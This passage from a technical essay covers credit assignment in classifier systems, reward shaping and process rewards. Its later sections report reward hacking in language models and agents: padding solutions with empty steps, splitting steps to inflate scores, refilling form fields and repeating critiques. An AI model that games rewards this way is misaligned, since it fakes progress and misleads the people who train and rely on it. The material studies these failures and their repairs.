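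### Two payment rules for ZCS

The 0.71 in that example comes from ZCS, a simplified classifier system that Stewart Wilson introduced in 1994. ZCS has no message list and no individual bids. It groups the rules that match the current input by the action they recommend, then picks one group, called the acting set, at random with probability proportional to the group's total strength.

Two descriptions of ZCS differ on how the acting set passes strength to the previous one. In Bull and Hurst's *ZCS Redux*, each acting rule puts a fraction $\beta$ of its strength into a common bucket. The program multiplies the contents by the discount factor $\gamma$ and divides the result equally among the rules in the previous acting set. The previous set can therefore never receive more than the acting set put in.

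Cliff and Ross (1995), in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, deduct the same fraction from the acting set but calculate the previous set's credit from the strongest set that could have acted. If that set has total strength $S_H$, the previous set receives $\beta\gamma S_H$, whether or not the strongest set acted.

With the usual settings, $\beta$ is 0.2, $\gamma$ is 0.71, and matching rules that don't act lose a tenth of their strength in tax. Suppose two sets have strengths of 1,000 and 100, and the weaker one wins, which happens one time in eleven.

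| | Payment funded by the acting set | Payment based on the strongest set |
|---|---|---|
| Acting set pays | 20 | 20 |
| Previous set receives | 14.2 | 142 |
| Effect of the payment on total credit | −5.8 | +122 |
| Tax on the stronger set | −100 | −100 |
| Change in total credit | −105.8 | +22 |

The payment based on the strongest set creates 122 units of credit, and even after the tax the total is higher than before. This is sensible because the previous rules reached a position from which the learner could have done well, and a payment of 14.2 would penalize them for a poor choice made later. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, likewise values a position by the best action available there. Strength then works as a forecast, and the sum of all forecasts need not stay fixed, though picking the highest of several uncertain forecasts can also cause inflation.

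Creating credit in some payments doesn't have to make the total grow over time. Let $M$ be the combined strength of all the matching sets, measured in multiples of the strongest. On average the acting set has a strength of at least $1/M$ in these units, because the strongest set alone contributes that much to the average. Adding up the payments and taxes, the expected change in total credit before any outside reward is at most

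$$0.142 - 0.1\left(M + \frac{1}{M}\right) \le -0.058.$$

The last step holds because $M + 1/M$ is never less than 2. So with the usual settings, the tax and the discount remove more credit on average than the payment rule creates. Without the tax, the payment rule can create more credit than the discount removes. With eight possible actions, one set at 1,000 and seven at 300, the acting set would pay about 105 on average while the previous set received 142.

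ZCS also adds new rules in two ways. When the genetic algorithm breeds rules, the parents give half of their strength to their offspring, so this creates no new strength. The offspring replace two existing rules, whose strength disappears. But when no rule matches the input, or the matching rules are too weak, the program creates a rule and gives it the average strength of the population. If the average is 100 and the new rule replaces one with a strength of 5, total strength rises by 95. Both descriptions of ZCS include this step, so even the version with fully funded payments doesn't conserve credit overall.

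### Schmidhuber's conserving designs

Kwee and colleagues object that Holland's economy can create credit. Their objection applies to any version that gives new rules fresh strength, as Holland's scheme does in their description. It also applies to both forms of ZCS when they invent rules, and to the payment based on the strongest set. It doesn't apply to the basic trade between rules or to the patent, where Holland and Burks explicitly keep the total constant. New designs can also fail to conserve credit. The market that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose gives every new agent an allowance and collects a small rent from whichever agent acts, but nothing makes the rents equal the allowances.

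Schmidhuber's 1987 PSALMs (Prototypical Self-referential Associating Learning Mechanisms) apply conservation to a much more flexible economy. Kwee and colleagues describe agents that bid for the right to act and may receive outside reward, as in Holland's system. These agents can also build, connect and modify other agents, and transfer credit to them. The aim was for the learner to improve how it assigns credit.

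Conservation matters more in such a system than in Holland's, because without it, agents that can transfer credit could give themselves any balance they liked, as Eurisko's H59 in effect did. But the freedom to transfer credit also allows theft, which Kwee and colleagues concede can happen in PSALM3, the last of the three designs.

The neural bucket brigade is Schmidhuber's 1989 network in which connection weights serve as money. Its units form small groups, and only the unit with the largest input in each group becomes active. When a unit becomes active, the connections that activated it pass part of their weight to the connections that activated the preceding units.

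Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, gives the rule for the connection from unit $i$ to an active unit $j$:

$$\Delta w_{ij}(t) = -\lambda c_{ij}(t) + \frac{c_{ij}(t-1)}{\text{net}_j(t-1)}\sum_{k\ \text{active}} \lambda c_{jk}(t) + \eta c_{ij}(t).$$

The contribution $c_{ij}$ is the connection's weight if unit $i$ has just been active, and 0 otherwise. The first term is what the connection pays, a fraction $\lambda$ of its contribution. The sum in the second term is what the connections leaving $j$ pay, and the fraction in front of it is this connection's share. The contributions of all the connections into $j$ add up to $\text{net}_j$, so their shares add up to 1 and together they receive the full payment. The last term is outside payoff, and $\eta$ is zero unless $j$ is an output unit and there is a payoff. Connections from the input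 units have no earlier connections to pay, so the weight they give up is lost, as it is with A in the three-rule chain.

The number of connections never changes, so the network doesn't need to supply credit to new ones. The environment determines whether there is a reward, but the size of the reward is proportional to $c_{ij}$, so the same correct answer brings in twice as much weight if the connection behind it is twice as heavy. In the three-rule chain, the reward was always 20, which tied the strengths to a final value of 200. The network has no such fixed point when the reward scales with its own weights.

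Schmidhuber tested the design on small problems, including XOR, in which the network must report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Over 20 runs, the network found a solution after an average of 619 examples, but a few more rounds of training could spoil most of these solutions. Reaching a stable solution took about 674 presentations of each of the four patterns, over four times as many examples in total. Schmidhuber traced the problem to competing units with almost equal inputs, where a little credit earned on one pattern could make a unit win on another pattern for which it gave the wrong answer. On a harder task, the network had to encode eight patterns in a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct them. It found solutions but couldn't keep them until Schmidhuber widened the layer.

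These experiments didn't include a version of the network that creates credit, so we can't tell whether conservation improved learning. Even with weight conserved, weight gained on one pattern could damage the network's answer to another. Schmidhuber also observed that a group of units can keep activating itself, with weight flowing steadily around the loop, and saw this as a possible form of short-term memory.

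## Can a closed loop pay itself?

Rules in a classifier system can form a loop like the one in Schmidhuber's network if each rule's message triggers the next rule and the last triggers the first. Each rule in the loop then receives credit from the rule it triggers, even if the loop never does anything useful.

If every payment comes out of the payer's own account, a closed loop can keep its credit but can't add to it. A related result covers learners that circle through their environment and collect a bonus on each lap.

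### A ring of three rules

Suppose rule A triggers B, B triggers C, and C triggers A, with starting strengths of 100, 40 and 10. At every step, each rule pays a tenth of its strength to the rule that triggered it, as in the bucket brigade, and no outside reward arrives. In the first step, A pays 10 to C, B pays 4 to A, and C pays 1 to B.

| Steps | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 150 |
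| 1 | 94 | 37 | 19 | 150 |
| 2 | 88.3 | 35.2 | 26.5 | 150 |
| 10 | 58.5 | 39.8 | 51.7 | 150 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |

The strengths even out because a rich rule pays more than it receives. After that, each rule pays 5 and receives 5 at every step, and the ring can continue forever. It still has influence, because a useful new rule with a strength of 40 would bid only 4 against a ring member's 5. Bidding also costs the ring nothing as a group, since each bid goes to another member. In the extreme case, an owner buys from itself and can outbid every rival at no cost.

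A small tax removes the ring slowly. If each rule loses 1% of its strength at every step, the total halves about every 69 steps and is about 55 after 100 steps.

The ring's total credit can grow without any outside reward if copying a rule creates credit. For example, with the 1% tax still in place, the program might copy one of the rules every 20 steps and give each copy a strength of 50 without deducting it from any existing account. After 100 steps and five copies, the ring would hold about 229 instead of 55, and it would eventually level off at about 275. Without the tax, it would gain 50 every 20 steps without limit. If each copy's strength came out of its parent's account, as it does when ZCS breeds rules, copying would leave the total unchanged.

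### The payment matrix

The same reasoning works for any number of rules and any arrangement of loops. Let $s_t$ be the list of strengths at step $t$. Let $M_{ij}$ be the fraction of rule $j$'s strength that is in rule $i$'s account one step later. For the untaxed ring,

$$s_{t+1} = M s_t, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column shows where one rule's strength goes. The first column shows that A keeps 90% and pays 10% to C. The new total is

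$$\sum_i s_i(t+1) = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i M_{ij}\Big) s_j(t),$$

so if no column adds up to more than 1, the total can't rise. In other words, no rule may keep and pass on more than it had.

The spectral radius of $M$ is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues and gives the long-run growth rate. For a matrix with no negative entries, each step multiplies some pattern of strengths by exactly this number. If the number were above 1, that pattern's total would grow, which the column sums rule out, so the spectral radius is at most 1 and a loop can't grow by itself. If a faulty program credited 12 for every 10 paid, the columns would add up to 1.02, and the ring's 150 would become about 1,087 after 100 steps.

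The column sums are a safer test than the spectral radius because payments change from one step to the next. Suppose A pays everything it has to B in odd steps, B pays everything it has to A in even steps, and the program doubles each payment. The matrix for each kind of step has a spectral radius of 1, because repeating the same step adds nothing once the payer's account is empty. But alternating the steps multiplies the credit by four every two steps. Requiring every column to add up to at most 1 rules out both matrices. If each step obeys this rule, any sequence of steps does too.

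The Hawkins–Simon condition in economics is a similar test for industries that supply one another. When goods move around a cycle of producers, it requires a spectral radius below 1, so that no cycle can sustain itself without outside input. The untaxed ring has a spectral radius of exactly 1, so it neither grows nor dies out. The 1% tax lowers the radius to 0.99. If one point of outside reward then arrived at every step, the total would settle at 100 instead of growing without limit.

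All this assumes that the ring's members trade only with each other. A rule outside the ring could still buy a member's message, which would move credit from that rule to the ring without changing the system's total.

### The cyclist that rode in circles

A learner can also move in a loop through its environment. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then to ride to a goal. A beginner rarely reaches a distant goal by chance, so a reward given only on arrival teaches it little at first. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping.

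In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

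This is outer reward hacking, because the trainer gave the bonuses to the whole learner. But the bonuses were meant to measure progress, much as a rule's strength is meant to measure its worth. Like the faulty ring, they failed because each lap created new reward that was never subtracted.

Klassen gives a smaller example in which every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move forward also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back add up to +1. Without discounting, a learner that keeps going back and forth will eventually collect more reward than one that finishes. If each move back also loses 3, the round trip adds up to −2, the same as without the bonus.

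### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe in general. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns a bonus of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the learner's discount factor. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward on average. Adding these bonuses leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

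The proof is short. Discount the bonuses along any path and add them up. The potential of each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

With a discount factor below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term on the right goes to zero as the path gets longer. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the learner started. The bonuses change the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ from $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that this holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

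Suppose a learner goes round a loop of four states, W, X, Y and Z, with potentials of 10, 11, 12 and 11, and the discount factor is 0.9. A designer pays the learner 1 for each move that raises the potential and nothing for other moves.

| Move | Potential-based bonus | Bonus only for approaching |
|---|---|---|
| W to X | −0.1 | 1 |
| X to Y | −0.2 | 1 |
| Y to Z | −2.1 | 0 |
| Z to W | −2.0 | 0 |
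| One lap, discounted | −3.44 | 1.90 |

The one-sided bonus yields 2 a lap, or 1.90 after discounting, so it gives the learner a reason to keep circling. The potential-based bonus yields −3.44 a lap, but this doesn't discourage circling, because the learner loses just as much in the long run whatever it does. Its total is −10 whether it circles forever or stands still in W forever.

The sign of a single lap's yield can therefore mislead. If all the potentials were negative, with W at −10, a lap could yield +3.44. The learner would still have no reason to circle, because every course of action would earn 10 in total. Negative potentials are common in practice. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, which Klassen describes, a learner must cross a grid where its moves go as intended 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the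 number of moves remaining.

Conversely, Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive factor, can make a worse policy look optimal in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may still find another bonus that is safe there.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why these bonuses are so harmless. Wiewiora proved that, for a learner that keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state, giving potential-based bonuses leads to the same updates as adding the potentials to the starting estimates and giving no bonuses. The bonuses are therefore equivalent to a hint given before training, and can save or waste a lot of time depending on how good the hint is.

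### Paying language models for each reasoning step

Language models can pad their reasoning much as the cyclist rode in circles. A process reward model is a second model trained to score each step of a solution. The trainer can add these scores to the reward for a correct final answer, so the language model learns which steps were good. We can treat the final reward as outside reward and the step scores as credit. A useless step with a positive score then gains credit without helping the solution.

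Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tried this on competition mathematics with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the test problems. Training with rewards for correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When they added step scores to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the training data and fell further in later passes.

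The model had learned to write large numbers of needless steps. One solution began with five sensible steps, which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It continued with steps containing only an emoji or a word such as "nothing". These scored as little as 0.12, but there were so many that the solution's total reward was 146. In Gao and colleagues' training settings, a correct answer was worth 5, so 42 empty steps at 0.12 each would total slightly more.

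The scorer's training helps explain this. A step was labelled correct if any of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. The label therefore shows whether the solution can still succeed, which a step that does nothing usually leaves unchanged. This makes the score closer to a potential than to a measure of progress, so adding up scores across steps rewards the model for steps that do nothing.

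Gao and colleagues tested two repairs, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so a step can lose reward but never gain it. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, with special rules for the last two steps. These rewards add up to the first step's score. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) instead let the lowest score determine the value of the whole solution. The table applies each rule to an invented solution whose three useful steps score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.93, with and without 40 empty steps that score 0.12 each.

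| Payment rule | Three useful steps | With 40 empty steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2.86 | 7.66 |
| Clip, threshold 0.5 | 0 | −15.2 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lowest score | 0.93 | 0.12 |

Padding a solution increases only the summed reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Clip alone reached 30.3%, Delta alone 30.7%, and the two together 31.4%. The repairs prevented the collapse, but even the best result was less than one percentage point above training on correct answers alone. A fixed penalty for each step was less reliable. In their tests on artificially padded solutions, a repetitive solution could still receive a higher reward than the original.

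Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it subtracts in the opposite order, so the theorem doesn't cover it. From any step onward, the total reward is that step's score plus the reward for a correct answer. The model can't gain reward by adding steps, but it might still prefer a step that scores well to one that makes a correct answer more likely.

Cheng and colleagues found that summing step scores made training collapse almost immediately. In one response they examined, the first three steps planned the solution and the next six carried it out, with some mistakes. Summing the scores made the planning steps more likely and the mistaken steps less likely, which pushes a model towards planning without solving anything. When they used the lowest step score instead of the sum, every step became less likely, and the likelihood of the first mistaken step fell the most.

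To use the lowest score without rewriting their training code, they multiplied each score $r_i$ by a weight:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i.$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the lowest score gets all the weight. Steps after the worst one then receive no credit or blame. Models trained this way did about as well as those trained on checked answers, in about 30% as many training steps. The best result came from also checking the answers to a tenth of the problems.

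Adding a step can't raise the lowest score, but leaving one out can. Cheng and colleagues saw models write a single step or none at all, though they dealt with the single-step case by changing the baseline they subtracted from the rewards. Training also collapsed within five updates when the answer checker accepted long, repetitive solutions as correct. No rule for scoring steps could fix this, because the failure was in the outside reward.

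Limiting the total reward is not enough to stop padding. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) based 40% of the reward on the fraction of steps their scorer judged correct, which can never exceed 1. Models responded by splitting simple operations into many small steps. If three out of four steps are correct, that part of the reward is 0.30. Splitting the three correct steps into 19 raises it to 0.38, though the mistake remains. Under another rule, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into one step.

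### Progress rewards for agents in 2026

Training on step rewards still produces loops. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques that resemble human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, and its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, warns that a web agent rewarded for each form field it fills may keep filling fields and never submit the form. The guide recommends rewarding steps only when the agent reaches the real goal.

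*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding progress with rewarding the level already reached. Its agents look through a series of images, use tools, save what they find and answer a question. A checking program divides each task into subgoals and measures progress as the fraction achieved with valid evidence. The agent's reward is the change in this fraction, minus a small penalty for errors.

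They prove that, without discounting, this is essentially the only kind of progress reward that can't pay for loops. Suppose a reward $F(x,y)$ depends only on progress before and after an action, and every closed loop earns zero in total. Staying at 0 is a loop, so $F(0,0)=0$. Define $h(x)=F(0,x)$. Going from 0 to $x$ and back must earn nothing, so $F(x,0)=-h(x)$. Going from 0 to $x$, then to $y$, then back to 0 must also earn nothing, and therefore

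$$F(x,y) = h(y) - h(x).$$

Every such reward is a difference in some potential, which in their experiments is simply the progress itself.

An agent rewarded at every step for its total progress so far can get more reward by not finishing the task. Suppose a task has five equal subgoals, the last of which is to answer, and the agent has ten steps. An agent that reaches 80% on the first step and then waits without answering receives 0.8 ten times, or 8 in total. An agent that progresses steadily and finishes at the tenth step receives only 5.5. If the reward is instead the change in progress at each step, the first agent receives 0.8 in total and the second receives 1.

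The experiments fit this, although the differences are modest. Chen and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that differed in the progress reward and tested each on two sets of tasks. The percentages are the share of tasks each version completed with valid evidence for every subgoal.

| Progress reward | 500 test tasks | 200 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |
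| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Level of progress at every step | 22.6% | 12.0% |

On the larger set, a bonus for changes did better than a bonus for the level, by 1.0 to 5.6 points (95% interval). A badly designed bonus can be worse than none, since the bonus for the level did slightly worse than no bonus for progress.

Rewarding the change in estimated progress, rather than its level, also limits the damage when the checker makes mistakes. If the checker overrates progress by 0.1 at each of 50 steps after the start, rewarding the level adds a total of 5 points of undeserved reward, while rewarding the change adds 0.1.

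### What the theorem leaves out

A reward that gives no net gain for completing a loop may still change which policy is best. Chen and colleagues' agent keeps its reward for partial progress even if it never answers, so stopping safely at 80% progress may bring more reward than a risky attempt to finish. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that Ng and colleagues' theorem rules this out when the potential is zero at the end of a task. In that case, an agent that gives up in a state with a potential of 8 loses those 8 points on its final move.

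Some designers leave this condition out on purpose. *Tev* (2026) also rewards agents for changes in progress, but makes a near miss worth more than an early failure, because an agent that never succeeds would otherwise have nothing to learn from. Any run that passes the final test still receives more reward than any run that fails. Rewarding each milestone only once is a similar compromise. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time bonuses can't build up through repetition but can still change which runs the learner prefers.

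The bonuses must also use the same discount factor as the learner. Suppose the learner in the four-state loop discounts by 0.9, but the designer gives bonuses equal to the undiscounted changes in potential, which are 1, 1, −1 and −1. These sum to zero, but because the gains come first, a lap starting at W has a discounted value of about 0.36, which gives the learner a reason to circle. *SHAPE* (2026) builds step rewards for language models from potentials with a discount factor that varies with length, so the theorem covers it only if the learner discounts its other rewards in the same way.

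The potential must also stay fixed during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the usual guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. Suppose a learner enters a state while its potential is 10, and an update raises the potential to 12 before the learner leaves. Without discounting, the learner gains 10 on entering and loses 12 on leaving. If the update lowers the potential to 8 instead, the learner keeps 2 unearned points. The sums cancel again if leaving a state deducts exactly the amount credited on entering it, which is the same bookkeeping that keeps the ring from growing.

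Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If the original reward favours riding in circles, the shaped reward will too. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner will find an optimal policy in a reasonable time.

Most importantly for an internal economy, the theorem compares whole policies and does not cover how the parts of the learner divide the credit. Suppose a route to the goal uses five rules, but only four help reach it. The total bonus is the same whichever rules collect it, so the fifth can take a share without changing which route is best.

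## How can useless rules earn credit when the total is conserved?

A useless rule can take credit that would otherwise have gone to useful rules. A parasitic rule takes credit from a chain of rules while adding nothing to the chain. R4 in Grefenstette's experiment was worse than a parasitic rule, because it gained credit while lowering the learner's reward.

### Four ways to live off a useful chain

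In the same three-rule chain, A, B and C act in turn, C's action earns a reward of 20, and each rule has settled at a strength of 200 and bids 20. A new rule, D, starts with a strength of 50 and bids 5. D's starting strength came out of its parent's account, so adding D created no credit.

D might just be active when the reward arrives. Suppose it responds to an outside message that is usually present when C acts. If the program splits the reward equally among active rules, C and D get 10 each.

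D might instead post a redundant message. C needs only B's message to act, but D's message also fits C's condition. The program then divides C's bid between the two senders, so B gets 10 instead of 20.

D could also become a middleman. It responds to B's message, does nothing useful, and posts a message that triggers C. D pays B 5, and C pays D 20 in the next cycle. This works only because Holland's auction is partly random. If each rule's chance of winning is proportional to its bid, D beats C one time in five. If the highest bid always won, D would have to pay more than 20 for a position it could resell for only 20.

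Finally, D can support other parasites. Suppose a rule E responds to an outside message and triggers D, which posts the redundant message. E never interacts with the useful chain, but D passes it credit received from C. The table gives the change in each account during the first episode, with E also starting at 50.

| What the newcomer does | A | B | C | D | E | Reward in | Credit out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
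| No newcomer | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | 20 | 20 |
| Shares the reward | 0 | 0 | −10 | +5 | | 20 | 25 |
| Posts a redundant message | 0 | −10 | 0 | +5 | | 20 | 25 |
| Acts as middleman | 0 | −15 | 0 | +15 | | 20 | 20 |
| Heads a parasitic chain | 0 | −10 | 0 | +5 | 0 | 20 | 25 |

In every row, the change in total credit equals the reward minus the payments to the outside. With a redundant message, B loses 10 and D gains 5, so the total falls by 5. This matches the reward of 20 minus the 25 that A and D pay to the outside. Someone who checked only the total would therefore find nothing wrong.

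The parasites also survive once the accounts have settled:

| What the newcomer does | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the reward | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| Posts a redundant message | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | |
| Acts as middleman | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | |
| Heads a parasitic chain | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

In each case D ends up exactly as strong as A, the rule the reward depends on. A genetic algorithm that picks parents by strength would breed from the two equally often. If the parasitic chain had ten members instead of two, they would all still settle at 100, because each passes on what it receives.

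In this example, the middleman makes the learner lose only a step, and the useful rules eventually get their 200 back. But if each payment shrinks to 71% of the bid, as in ZCS, the extra link reduces what reaches B from 14.2 to about 10.

### Shared reward as a commons

Baum and Durdanovic attribute the tragedy of the commons under shared reward to unclear ownership. Many rules are active at once in Holland's systems, so none of them clearly owns the reward. Suppose D's action lowers the reward from 20 to 16. D receives half, which is 8, and pays its bid of 5, so it gains 3 while the learner loses 4. D would profit until its interference cut the reward to 10, when its half would only cover its bid.

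More rules will then join in. Suppose each active rule pays a fixed cost of 1, and each one after the first lowers the reward by 0.5. With $n$ rules active, each receives

$$\frac{20 - 0.5(n-1)}{n}.$$

This stays above 1 until there are 13 active rules. By then the reward has fallen to 14 and the rules pay a total of 13 to be active, so the economy keeps 1 per episode, compared with 19 if only one rule were active. A single owner of the reward would have no reason to admit the other twelve rules, but here no rule can exclude them.

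Baum and Durdanovic argue that having one active rule is best for the learner but unstable, because a second rule gains by joining. They conclude that such a system can't break its problem into parts and leave each part to maximise its own income. They make the same criticism of Eurisko and of Tierra and Avida, two simulated ecologies of evolving computer programs.

It is harder to say how much of the classifier systems' poor record this explains. Baum and Durdanovic write that these systems never managed to chain rules together to solve interesting problems, and cite a 1989 review by Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg. Their judgement covers a decade of work by many people, and slow credit assignment or badly tuned settings could have caused the same failures without any parasites.

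### What goes into a bid

An economic model of the bucket brigade shows why a rule's price need not reflect its usefulness. In Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, a typical rule has only two expectations: the probability $p$ that another rule will buy its message, and the price $R$ it will get. Suppose the rule has wealth $w$ and pays $B$ for its input. It ends with $w - B + R$ if it sells and $w - B$ if it doesn't. A rule that is indifferent to risk breaks even on average when

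$$w = p(w - B + R) + (1-p)(w - B), \qquad \text{so} \qquad B = pR.$$

A rule that sells half the time at 20 therefore bids 10, and the redundant sender, which sells every time at 10, bids the same. The formula does not account for what the learner would have earned without the message. Smith also points out that strength is a currency for reproduction, so a behaviour that earns strength spreads even if the beliefs behind it are inaccurate.

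The formula also ignores how much a rule's income varies, which Smith blames for instability in long chains. This can favour parasites. For example, a useful rule that sells for 20 half the time settles around a strength of 100. One time in 32, its next five purchases all fail to sell, which cuts its strength to 59 and its bid to 5.9. A parasite with a small, reliable income of 7 now outbids it, even though the rule is as useful as before.

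Changes in price also shrink as they pass back along a chain. Smith attributes an extreme form of this to all the rules having the same attitude to risk. Suppose every rule in the three-rule chain bids a tenth of its strength, and the reward rises and falls smoothly between 10 and 30 every 20 episodes. C's bid then moves only about 3.2 either side of 20, B's about 1.0 and A's about 0.3. In a chain of eight, the first rule's bid would move by about a thousandth of a point. The early rules keep roughly the same strength whether rewards are high or low, so a parasite among them loses almost nothing when the chain stops working for a while.

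Long chains were a recognised problem by 1987, when the conference volume *Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* included two papers by Rick Riolo, one on how the bucket brigade performs on long sequences and one on default hierarchies. A default hierarchy pairs a general rule with a more specific one that outbids it in the exceptions. But suppose both rules earn 20 when they are right, and the specific rule bids a fifth of its strength while the general rule bids a tenth. Their strengths settle at 100 and 200, so both bid 20 and the specific rule loses its priority. The general rule then starts winning some of the exceptions, where it is wrong, and can cover its losses there with what it earns elsewhere.

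### Useful chains that go broke

The same market can eliminate useful rules. Baum and Durdanovic observe that a set of rules is stable only if each rule is followed, on average, by one that bids more. Otherwise the earlier rule pays more for its position than it gets back.

People who write rules by hand tend to break this condition because they use high bids to set priorities. Suppose a robot's rule for stopping at obstacles always bids 50 so that it will win, and a routine steering rule that acts next bids 20. The stopping rule loses 30 each time. If it starts with 200, it has 20 left after six obstacles and can no longer make its bid, although the robot may need it more than any other rule. A middleman that buys at 5 and sells at 20 easily meets the condition.

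This limits what the economy can learn. The classifier system language can in principle express any computation, but Baum and Durdanovic say it isn't clear that financially stable rule sets can. They blame the problem for the weakness of their first system, Hayek1, which used simple rules similar to Holland's. It had to rearrange coloured blocks to match a model stack, and it managed large stacks only when it was also rewarded for partial progress. They report this in one sentence, as background to a later version, so it's hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from unstable chains and how much from the usual trouble of learning from a rare reward.

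### Parasites and rules that have not settled

Defenders of the bucket brigade include Westerdale (1989), in *A Defense of the Bucket Brigade*. One argument in its favour is that some rules that look like parasites are just rules whose credit has not settled yet.

Suppose a useless rule inherits a strength of 100 from its parent and keeps winning auctions but never earns any credit back. Its strength falls to 48 after seven wins and to about 10 after 22. Anyone who inspected the population early on would see that the rule was still strong and might conclude that the payment scheme was rewarding it, when it actually loses strength with every win. If it wins only one episode in 50, the fall to 10 takes about 1,100 episodes. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because the early rules in a long useful chain look useless until credit reaches them.

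But waiting doesn't remove the parasites in the four ledgers, whose strengths settle at 100 or 200, and 1,000 episodes didn't remove R4. Waiting works against rules that are using up the strength they started with, but not against rules that regularly receive credit.

A rule that seems redundant may be a useful backup. Suppose B and D each fail to post their message in one episode out of ten, independently, and C can act on either message. The learner earns 19.8 on average with both rules and 18 with only one. Removing either rule would lower the average by 1.8, so neither is a parasite. But each receives 9.9 on average, more than five times the 1.8 it adds.

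A scheme that conserves total credit will sometimes have to give a rule more or less than it contributes, because the rules' contributions don't generally add up to the total. Giving each rule exactly what it adds would distribute only 3.6 of the 19.8 and leave the rest unassigned. In the original chain, A, B and C are all essential, so removing any one of them loses the full 20, and crediting each with its contribution would take 60 from a reward of 20. The bucket brigade avoids this by having each rule pass on the 20 it receives.

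### Taxes and divided payments

The simplest remedy is a tax, which eliminates rules that have no income. Parasites have an income, and a tax on idle rules misses them because they are active. A tax on all active rules can weaken useful rules more than parasites. If each rule loses 1% of its strength whenever it acts, and D is taking half the reward, C and D settle at 91, B at 83 and A at 75. If the program then deletes its weakest rule to make room for a new one, it deletes A, a useful rule.

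Dividing each payment among the senders is stricter than paying each sender in full. If C paid its full 20 to every rule whose message it used, nine redundant senders would settle at 200 each and hold 1,800 between them, all of it sustained by credit that the program had created. With equal shares, B and the nine parasites hold only 200 altogether, so conservation does limit what parasites can hold. However, the parasites get 180 of that 200, and B drops to 20 from the 200 it would have kept if C paid every sender in full. A's credit drops with B's. Equal shares also favour parasites that multiply, because one redundant sender takes half of C's payment and two take two thirds.

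A fairer rule would divide the payment in proportion to what each sender bid for its own input. B bids 20 and D bids 5, so B gets 16 of C's 20 and D gets 4. Each loses a fifth of its bid, and their strengths shrink together until B has 160 and D has 40. D can no longer gain on B, and producing offspring doesn't help if parents provide their offspring's strength, because the parasites still hold 40 in total. But the rule never forces D out, and a parasite that began with more strength would keep a larger share indefinitely. Proportional shares protect B from newcomers with little credit, but they don't establish which of the two messages mattered.

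### Shorter chains and linked rules

Wilson (1987), in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, proposed changing the structure of the chains instead. Wilson was concerned that the bucket brigade might not adequately reinforce long sequences of actions, and suggested having the system form a hierarchy of modules so that each chain of payments stayed short even when the whole sequence was long.

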